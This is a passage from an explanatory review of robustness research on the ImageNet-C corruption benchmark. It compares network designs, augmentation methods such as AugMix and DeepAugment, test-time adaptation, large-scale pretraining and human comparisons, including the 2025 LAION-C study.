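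Clean accuracy predicted the results more closely in a side experiment. Hendrycks and Dietterich retrained the last layer of existing networks to sort pictures into 25 broad types, such as bird or vehicle, then tested them on subtypes that had not been in the training data. All the networks did noticeably worse on the unfamiliar subtypes, and nearly all stayed close to the trend predicted by their ordinary ImageNet accuracy.

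### What reduced the errors, and what did not

Hendrycks and Dietterich then tried newer network designs and several ways of altering ResNet-50 or its input. A dash marks a figure they did not give. The clean error for stylized training comes from the team that devised the method.

| Network or method | Clean error, % | mCE | Relative mCE | mFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 | 58.0 |
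| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 | 56.4 |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9 | 66.4 | 84.6 | 46.9 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 | 52.4 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 | 43.2 |
| Multigrid network | 24.6 | 73.3 | – | – |
| MSDNet | 24.6 | 73.6 | – | – |
| ResNet-50, contrast equalization | 23.6 | 74.5 | – | – |
| ResNet-50, ordinary and stylized images | 25.4 | 69.3 | – | – |
| ResNet-50, denoising | – | 82.1 | – | – |
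| CondenseNet, larger | 26.3 | 80.8 | – | – |
| CondenseNet, smaller | 28.9 | 84.6 | – | – |

The largest gains came from DenseNets and ResNeXts. A DenseNet passes the output of each layer to all the later layers in the same block, and a ResNeXt splits each block into parallel branches and adds up their results. Hendrycks and Dietterich suggest that extra representations, redundancy and capacity keep such networks stable when part of the image is damaged, but they did not run an experiment that separates the three.

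Higher clean accuracy does not fully explain the gains. DenseNet-121 makes more mistakes than ResNet-50 on clean images but fewer on corrupted ones. ResNeXt-101's Relative mCE of 80.1 also limits the headline claim. The claim holds from AlexNet through VGG to ResNet but not for these designs, the first of which appeared only about a year after ResNet.

Larger networks were more robust within both new families. Relative mCE was more than eight points lower for DenseNet-161 than for DenseNet-121, and for ResNeXt-101 than for ResNeXt-50. It changed much less in the older families, going from 123.3 to 122.9 between VGG-11 and VGG-19, and from 103.9 to 105.0 between ResNet-18 and ResNet-50.

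The 38-corruption comparison in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* supports the DenseNet result better than the ResNeXt one. DenseNet-161 averaged 49.4% accuracy on corrupted images, compared with 46.1% for ResNet-101, a deeper ResNet with almost the same clean accuracy. ResNeXt-50 averaged 45.6%, no better than ResNet-101.

Multigrid networks and MSDNets are multiscale networks, which process coarse and fine versions of the image side by side in every layer. Ordinary networks combine information from across the whole image more gradually. Hendrycks and Dietterich think that early access to this information helps a network suppress pixel noise, and the Multigrid network did especially well on the noise corruptions. Neither design noticeably improved stability on ImageNet-P.

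Contrast equalization is a preprocessing step borrowed from speech recognition, where standardizing the input had already helped. This version evens out the range of brightness within small regions of the picture and limits how much it raises the contrast. Hendrycks and Dietterich took an already trained ResNet-50 and trained it for five more passes through the data on images treated this way. Its Corruption Error fell slightly on nearly every corruption.

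### Stylized images and the shape explanation

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made the stylized images for *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* by repainting every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting. This destroys the object's natural texture but mostly preserves its shape. They suspected that networks relied too much on texture, and tested this with pictures such as a cat with elephant skin. When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 22.1% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and about 81% for one trained only on stylized images.

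Geirhos and colleagues argue that noise and snow easily disturb texture, while an object's outline survives. Training on ordinary and stylized images together lowered the Corruption Error on 13 of the 15 corruptions and raised it slightly on the other two, zoom blur and brightness. Further training on ordinary images alone brought clean accuracy back up from 74.6% to 76.7%, but also raised mCE from 69.3 to 73.8.

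The network trained only on stylized images relied on shape far more than the ordinary one, yet its mCE was slightly worse, at 77.3. However, its clean accuracy was only 60.2%. A calculation from the published scores puts its accuracy on corrupted images at about 39%, the same as the ordinary network's, so it lost about 21 points where the ordinary network lost 37. It did much better than the ordinary network on noise but much worse on defocus blur, zoom blur, brightness and JPEG compression. Reliance on shape probably explains part of the gain, but not all of it.

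### The failures

Removing noise from pictures before classifying them made the network less robust, raising mCE from 76.7 to 82.1. Hendrycks and Dietterich used non-local means, which replaces each pixel with an average of pixels that have similar surroundings. They set its strength from an estimate of the noise in each picture, so that it would barely change clean pictures. But it seems to have removed fine detail from noise-free pictures, and the slight blur increased error on the other corruptions by more than the method reduced it on noise.

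Stability training also failed on ImageNet-C. The technique penalises a network when its predictions for a distorted image differ from its predictions for the clean one. *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training* (2016) introduced it and reported better performance on noisy and corrupted data. Hendrycks and Dietterich trained nine versions, combining three strengths of uniform noise with three sizes of penalty, for five passes through the data each. All nine had a higher mCE than the ordinary ResNet-50, and none improved even on the noise corruptions. mFR improved by one point, from 58 to 57.

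This is fairly weak evidence against stability training in general, because the strongest noise Hendrycks and Dietterich trained with ranged over only ±0.1. Its standard deviation was about 0.06, lower than that of even the mildest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C.

Another attempt averaged a network's predictions over ten views of each picture: the four corners, the centre, and the mirror image of each. This raised accuracy, but mCE improved no faster than clean accuracy did, and each picture took ten times the computation.

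Hendrycks and Dietterich also tested whether simpler networks generalise better. They used two CondenseNets, which are slimmed-down networks for devices such as phones, and found that small size did not make them more robust. The smaller one did worse than the larger on both clean and corrupted images. The larger one did clearly worse than DenseNet-121, which has a similar clean error, but about as well as VGG-19 with batch normalization.

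### A different order on ImageNet-P

The networks rank differently when the test is whether their predictions stay the same under perturbation. VGG-19 has a better mFR than ResNet-18 (66.9 against 72.8) but a worse mCE (88.9 against 84.7). Its mFR advantage comes mostly from perturbations that move the image. Its Flip Rate is 41 on translation, against 63 for ResNet-18, and is 12 to 17 points lower on rotation, tilt and scale. ResNet-18 is level or slightly ahead on the two noise perturbations and seven points ahead on motion blur.

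The seven networks rank in the same order by mFR as by clean error, except that AlexNet and SqueezeNet swap places. On ImageNet-C, ResNet-18 does better than its clean error would suggest. Under shot noise, even ResNet-50, the steadiest of the seven, labeled about 17% of frames differently from the clean picture.

Hendrycks and Dietterich write that batch normalization made VGG-19 more robust to corruptions but less robust to perturbations. The claim about perturbations is true only by mT5D, the measure they plotted, which rose from 78.6 to 80.5. Robustness improved by mFR, which fell from 66.9 to 65.1. With batch normalization, the top prediction changed less often on six of the ten perturbations, but the top-five list changed more on seven.

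Larger DenseNets and ResNeXts improved on both benchmarks at once, so there was no general trade-off between handling corruptions and staying steady.

### A broken defence that steadied predictions

The largest improvement in stability came from a method meant for something else. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, proposed a defence against images that an attacker has altered to fool a network. Adversarial training already teaches a network to give the altered image its correct label. Logit pairing adds a penalty when the network's raw scores for the labels, called logits, differ between the clean image $x_i$ and its altered version $\tilde{x}_i$:

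$$J+\frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}L\big(z(x_i),z(\tilde{x}_i)\big)$$

Here $J$ is the usual adversarial training loss, $z$ gives the logits, $L$ measures the difference between them, $m$ is the number of images in the batch, and $\lambda$ is the penalty's weight. Kannan and colleagues reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet against attackers who knew the network completely and tried to force a particular wrong label, compared with 3.9% for their own adversarial training without the pairing.

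The defence did not last. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, let the attack run for up to 1,000 steps, where the original tests had stopped at 10, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. (They attacked the publicly released network. The developers told them that the original figures came from other networks, which they had not released.)

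Hendrycks and Dietterich used Tiny ImageNet-P, the 64-pixel edition, to test a public ResNet-50 fine-tuned with logit pairing. Flips fell by 41% and Top-5 Distance by 40%, and robustness improved across noise, blur, weather and digital perturbations.

A network can therefore become much steadier under ordinary small changes while remaining vulnerable to a determined attacker. The result does not show that defences against attackers make networks more accurate on corrupted images, because it comes from one network on small pictures and Hendrycks and Dietterich give no accuracy figures with it. On CIFAR-10-P, adversarial training produced fewer flips but more mistakes, and the same pattern appears on full-size images. *NoisyMix* (2022) lists an adversarially trained ResNet-50 with an mFR of 33.3, compared with 58.0 for the ordinary network. Its accuracy was lower, at 63.9% on clean images (against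 about 76%) and 32.1% on ImageNet-C (against about 39%).

*A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that standard adversarial training can sharply reduce accuracy on corrupted images, especially with fog and low contrast, and presents this as a disagreement with the logit-pairing result. The two findings are compatible, since the logit-pairing result was about flips rather than accuracy. Adversarial training also doesn't always reduce accuracy on corrupted images. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) describes a prevalent view that adversarial training hurts or fails to help, but finds that plain adversarial training can match a more elaborate variant that improves accuracy on corruptions.

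On real video, too, a network can be steadier but less accurate. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* scored networks on the worst of several near-identical frames from a clip. On one of its two video sets, adversarially trained networks did 6.7 percentage points better on average than their accuracy on the clip's central frame would predict. But the adversarially trained ResNet-50s were still 8.5 points less accurate on those worst frames than an ordinary ResNet-50.

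## Why have scores improved since 2019, and do they show robustness to new conditions?

The standard ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7. By the end of 2020, researchers had lowered it to 45.4 without changing the network's design, and in 2023 a much larger network scored 28.2. Researchers achieved these improvements by altering the training images, adapting the network to the test images, and training on far more data. However, a better score doesn't always mean that a network will perform well under new conditions.

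### Altering the training images

AugMix, which Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2019, starts from simple operations such as rotating an image, shifting it or reducing its number of colour levels. It draws three random chains of one to three operations, applies each chain to a copy of the photograph, and averages the results with random weights $w_i$. It then blends that average with the original photograph $x$:

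$$x' = m\,x+(1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3}w_i\,c_i(x)$$

Here $c_i$ is a chain and $m$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A long chain by itself can make a picture unrecognisable. Blending gives a lot of variety while keeping the result close to the original.

For each photograph, the network sees the original and two such blends, and a penalty discourages it from treating them differently. If $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are its predicted probabilities for the three images and $M$ is their average, the penalty is

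$$\tfrac{1}{3}\big(\mathrm{KL}(p_0\|M)+\mathrm{KL}(p_1\|M)+\mathrm{KL}(p_2\|M)\big)$$

where KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The penalty is zero when all three predictions agree. Stability training, which failed in Hendrycks and Dietterich's tests, had a similar penalty but used only faint noise. On CIFAR-10-C, random chains alone cut one network's error from 26.9% to 17.0%. Adding the penalty brought it to 14.7%, adding the blending instead brought it to 13.1%, and adding both brought it to 11.2%.

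Hendrycks and colleagues excluded from AugMix any operation that adds noise or blur or changes contrast, colour, brightness or sharpness, to follow the rule against training on test corruptions. AugMix lowered their ResNet-50's mCE from 80.6 to 68.4, its mFR from 57.2 to 37.4 and its clean error from 23.9% to 22.4%.

Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, report an mCE of 65.3 for AugMix, compared with the usual baseline of 76.7. They also introduced DeepAugment, which randomly alters the weights and internal signals of a network built to compress or enlarge pictures, then passes each training image through it. The output is recognisable but oddly distorted. DeepAugment alone lowered mCE to 60.4, and combining it with AugMix lowered mCE to 53.6. The combination raised accuracy on corrupted images from the baseline's 39% or so to about 58%.

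Much simpler changes also help. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* describes a ResNet-50 that was trained further with Gaussian noise added to half of its images. Its accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 49.4%, with almost no loss on clean images. Gaussian noise is one of the test corruptions, so this breaks the rule against training on them, but accuracy also rose from 42.3% to 47.1% on the 12 corruptions that aren't noise. Training with speckle noise, which is only in the validation set, raised overall accuracy to 46.4%.

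Earlier studies had found little or no such benefit. The strength of the noise seems to matter a lot. The best standard deviation was about 0.5, which is stronger than the harshest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. Training on ImageNet-C's own five noise strengths gave nearly the same overall accuracy (49.2%) but lower accuracy on the other 12 corruptions (45.2%).

### Do the gains carry over to other corruptions?

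AugMix contains no motion blur, but overlaying shifted copies of a picture produces something very like it. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* offers a way to measure such resemblances. A network trained on ordinary images turns each picture into a list of numbers, its features. For any alteration $t$, let $f(t)$ be the average change in those features when $t$ is applied to a sample of pictures. The distance between a training method and a corruption is then

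$$d=\min_{a\in A}\big\|f(a)-\mathbb{E}_c[f(c)]\big\|$$

where $A$ is a large sample of the method's alterations and the average is over random versions of the corruption. Only the closest alteration counts. The reason is an experiment that mixed impulse noise and motion blur in training: error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images had it. A network can apparently learn a good deal from rare examples.

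The study trained networks with each of the 512 combinations of nine basic operations and tested them on CIFAR-10-C. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between a combination's distance from the corruption and the network's error was above 0.6, so combinations closer to a corruption usually led to lower error on it. Brightness was one of the three exceptions.

If resemblance explains the gains, they should shrink on corruptions that look different. The same team made 30 new corruptions, kept the ten farthest from ImageNet-C by a related distance, and set their strengths so that an ordinary network would make about as many errors on them as on the originals. They fixed this procedure before checking how the training methods performed. The result, ImageNet-C-bar, includes sparkles, checkerboards and wave patterns. The table gives average error for ResNet-50s on corruptions generated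 in memory. The last two columns show the improvement over ordinary training.

| Training method | ImageNet-C error, % | ImageNet-C-bar error, % | Gain on ImageNet-C, points | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| Gaussian noise in a random patch | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| Stylized images | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
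| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch noise and AugMix score equally well on ImageNet-C, but on the new corruptions AugMix kept about 60% of its gain and patch noise only about an eighth. Even the strongest method, DeepAugment with AugMix, cut error by 31 points on single-frequency noise but by only about two on dark "inverse sparkles".

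ImageNet-C-bar doesn't seem to be harder in general, since three of five networks that did not rely mainly on augmentation did better on it than on ImageNet-C. The study also notes that ImageNet-C's four validation corruptions closely resemble the test corruptions, so tuning on them is unlikely to reveal that a method won't generalise. It recommends a separate validation set of corruptions unlike those in the test set.

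### Do they carry over to natural images?

The corruptions in ImageNet-C-bar are still artificial. In 2020, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* argued that robustness to synthetic corruptions does little to predict robustness to natural changes, and that augmentation does not significantly improve the latter. *The Many Faces of Robustness* disputed this using several new test sets. ImageNet-R has 30,000 drawings, toys, sculptures and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. Real Blurry Images has 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr. In a third set, models classify shop fronts in Google Street View pictures by type of business. The training pictures come from North America, and some of the test pictures come from France. All figures below are error rates in per cent for a ResNet-50.

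| Test images | Ordinary | AugMix | DeepAugment | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, four blurs | 65 | 54 | 55 | 45 |
| Real Blurry Images | 58.7 | 54.4 | 54.2 | 51.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 63.9 | 58.9 | 57.8 | 53.2 |
| French shop fronts | 56.7 | 55.4 | 59.1 | – |

Some gains did carry over, and the networks rank similarly on real and artificial blur. Hendrycks and colleagues call the results "a resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks, which seems too strong because the combined method cut error by 20 points on artificial blur but by only 7 on real blur. On ImageNet-R it cut error by almost 11 points, while speckle-noise training cut it by less than two.

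Every network made about twice as many mistakes on the French shop fronts as on North American ones, and augmentation barely helped. For pictures of clothes that varied in size, viewpoint and how much of the garment was hidden, augmentation helped little more than better performance on ordinary pictures would predict.

The two teams' conclusions may be compatible if robustness carries over mainly to conditions that resemble the artificial corruptions. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* suggests this explanation but did not test it on real photographs. A method that helps with artificial blur has a fair chance of helping with real blur, but no particular reason to help with French architecture.

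### Adapting to the test images

*Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (Schneider, Rusak and colleagues, 2020) does not change how networks are trained. Batch normalization, which ResNet-50 and many other networks use, subtracts each internal signal's mean and divides by its spread. After training, the network normally keeps using the means and spreads computed from its training images. Fog or noise shifts the signals, so the stored values no longer match them and later layers receive input on the wrong scale.

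The remedy is to estimate the values again from the corrupted images, which requires no labels and no change to the network's learned weights. When only a few images are available, Schneider and colleagues combine the old mean $\mu_s$ with the mean $\mu_t$ of the $n$ new images, and treat the spread in the same way:

$$\bar\mu=\frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_s+\frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_t$$

$N$ sets the weight of the old values. With $N=16$ and a single new image, the new image gets only 1/17 of the weight, but ResNet-50's mCE still fell from 76.7 to 71.4. It fell to 65.0 with eight images and to 62.2 with all 50,000 images of each corruption and severity. For the ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, mCE fell from 53.6 to 45.4.

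Hendrycks and Dietterich test a network on each image separately, as if it had just encountered the corruption. Schneider and colleagues instead measure how well a network does after it adapts to a batch of images that all share one corruption at one severity. Such batches are realistic for a medical scanner with a constant flaw or a car in a long sandstorm, but less so for a website that receives photographs from everywhere. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled all the corruptions and severities together, adaptation reduced error only from 61.1% to 60.9%.

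Correcting a few averages restored more than 11 points of accuracy, so much of the useful information must have survived the corruption, and the network had been processing it incorrectly. Adaptation also reduced error on ImageNet-R from 63.8% to 59.9%, but error stayed above 99% on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs chosen because ResNet-50 gets them wrong.

Later methods adapt much more than just the averages. Rusak and colleagues reported an mCE of 22.0 in 2021, but their network had adapted to the test images, so the score isn't directly comparable with those from the original procedure.

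Adaptation stopped helping when the network was pretrained on enough data. A ResNeXt-101 pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images scored 51.7 without adaptation and 51.6 with it, and adaptation made a larger version slightly worse.

### Very large training sets

*DINOv2* (2023) describes a family of networks trained on 142 million unlabelled images. To test them on ImageNet, the researchers froze each network and trained only a simple classifier on its features. The largest network scored 28.2 on ImageNet-C and the smallest 54.4. It's unclear from the results table whether these figures are mCEs. If they are, the largest network mislabelled roughly 22% of the corrupted images, compared with 13.5% of the clean ones. It still led a public ImageNet-C leaderboard in 2024, according to Shen, Hu and colleagues' *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to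 Human Performance*.

With training sets this large, it is hard to know which kinds of images are new to a network. Hendrycks and colleagues had already run into this problem in 2020. Training on Instagram images cut a ResNeXt-101's error on ImageNet-R from 57.5% to 24.2%, but Instagram has many drawings and cartoons like those in ImageNet-R. Extra training on a larger part of ImageNet, which excludes such pictures, lowered a ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 65.8 but its ImageNet-R error only from 63.9% to 62.8%.

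Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, make the same argument about ImageNet-C. Blurry, noisy and heavily compressed pictures are common on the web, so a network trained on web images may do well on them because it has practised. They offer three kinds of evidence, using LAION, a huge collection of captioned web images:

- **Examples.** Searching LAION for the names of the corruptions and related ideas easily turned up similar pictures.
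- **Difficulty.** Current networks' scores level off at a high accuracy on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C, but are lower and more spread out on Li and colleagues' new distortions.
- **Feature distance.** They compared collections of images by the average and spread of their features. The distance from LAION was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for the new distortions.

The new test set, LAION-C, applies six distortions at five strengths to 273 ImageNet pictures in each of 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned a large network on the distortions to check that the pictures still held enough information to be classified. The table shows the network's accuracy before and after fine-tuning.

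| Distortion | What it does | Before, % | After, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Rebuilds the picture from small pictures of similar colour | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Vertical lines | Breaks the picture into bent vertical line segments | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Glitched | Shifts strips of the picture and its colour channels | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Luminance checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares | 88.2 | 97.8 |
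| Geometric shapes | Covers the picture with overlapping shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Stickers | Pastes pieces of other images over it | 24.6 | 67.4 |

The evidence that ImageNet-C is familiar is good but not conclusive. Finding examples doesn't show how common they are, though the mixing experiment with impulse noise suggests that a small share may be enough. Difficulty is only a proxy for novelty, and here it is partly built in, because Li and colleagues chose distortions that challenged current networks and set the highest strength so that either people or a standard network would do no better than chance. The checkerboard also shows that an unusual distortion can be fairly easy. The feature distances come from a network trained on captioned images, which may have learned to treat blurred and sharp pictures alike.

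Exposure to web images can't fully explain good scores either, and the training method evidently matters as well as the number of images. In the DINOv2 comparison, a very large network trained on two billion LAION images scored 45.3, where lower is better. That was far worse than DINOv2's 28.2 and slightly worse than the 43.9 of a smaller network trained on the full ImageNet collection of about 14 million images.

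### People and networks

Li and colleagues tested 58 networks and 19 people on LAION-C. The people sat in a dark room, saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and chose among the 16 classes, in 11,400 trials overall. The best person and the best network did about equally well on mosaic, glitched and vertical-line pictures, though people did better at the strongest setting of vertical lines. The best network did much better on the other three distortions.

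This is evidence against the idea that networks do well only on the kinds of images they were trained on, since their training data probably didn't include these distortions. But the networks got different pictures wrong than people did, and Li and colleagues think the networks probably used cues such as the background. Sorting pictures into 16 broad classes is also much easier than choosing among ImageNet's 1,000.

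Shen and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion a year earlier. They had 7,718 people classify pictures online, also into 16 classes, and used 14 ordinary corruptions, nine of them from ImageNet-C. They covered the whole range from an untouched picture to one with no visible information left, rather than five fixed severities. None of their 21 networks, which included DINOv2, matched people's accuracy across that range. The gap was widest for blur. Three networks overtook people under Gaussian noise, but only after about 85% of the visual information was gone.

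The disagreement probably has more to do with the kinds of distortion tested than with how the studies measured human performance. Networks had their largest leads in LAION-C where shapes or stickers covered the object, which Shen and colleagues did not test. Li and colleagues also took the best network for each distortion, while Shen and colleagues asked whether any single network could match people over the full range. Shen and colleagues used the average person rather than the best and showed each picture for only a fifth of a second, but both choices should have made people look worse, and people still did better than the networks.

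Shen and colleagues also found that ImageNet-C's five severities cover only 33% to 59% of that range, depending on the corruption. Its Gaussian noise almost entirely skips the milder half, where people still see well. At severity 5, some errors are unavoidable because the object is hidden, and a model that answers correctly may be relying on the background.

### How researchers use the benchmark in 2026

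Researchers still regularly use ImageNet-C, often as one test among several. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) reports results on it alongside a set of 12 corruptions that take account of a scene's three-dimensional layout, corrupted versions of newer ImageNet photographs, and ImageNet-C-bar. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), a survey of networks that keep adjusting as conditions change, lists ImageNet-C among the field's benchmarks. Researchers also continue to study training with noise. *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (2026) tests a version that adds noise at intervals during training.

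Some researchers now use the corruptions to test predictions about networks. *STAMP* (2026) presents a way to rank networks by how well they will handle unfamiliar images, without access to those images. Across 27 networks, its ranking correlated at 0.905 with their accuracy on ImageNet-C. The correlation was weakest for the contrast corruption, at 0.756.

Some later papers calculate mCE differently. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) predicts a network's robustness from the network itself. It calculates mCE on the small CIFAR images, uses 19 corruptions instead of 15, and divides by the errors of a ResNet-18 instead of AlexNet. *CORE-STACK+* (2026) also averages over all 19 corruptions. It then subtracts clean error from mCE to measure the damage from corruption, which makes sense only if its mCE is an error rate that hasn't been divided by AlexNet's.
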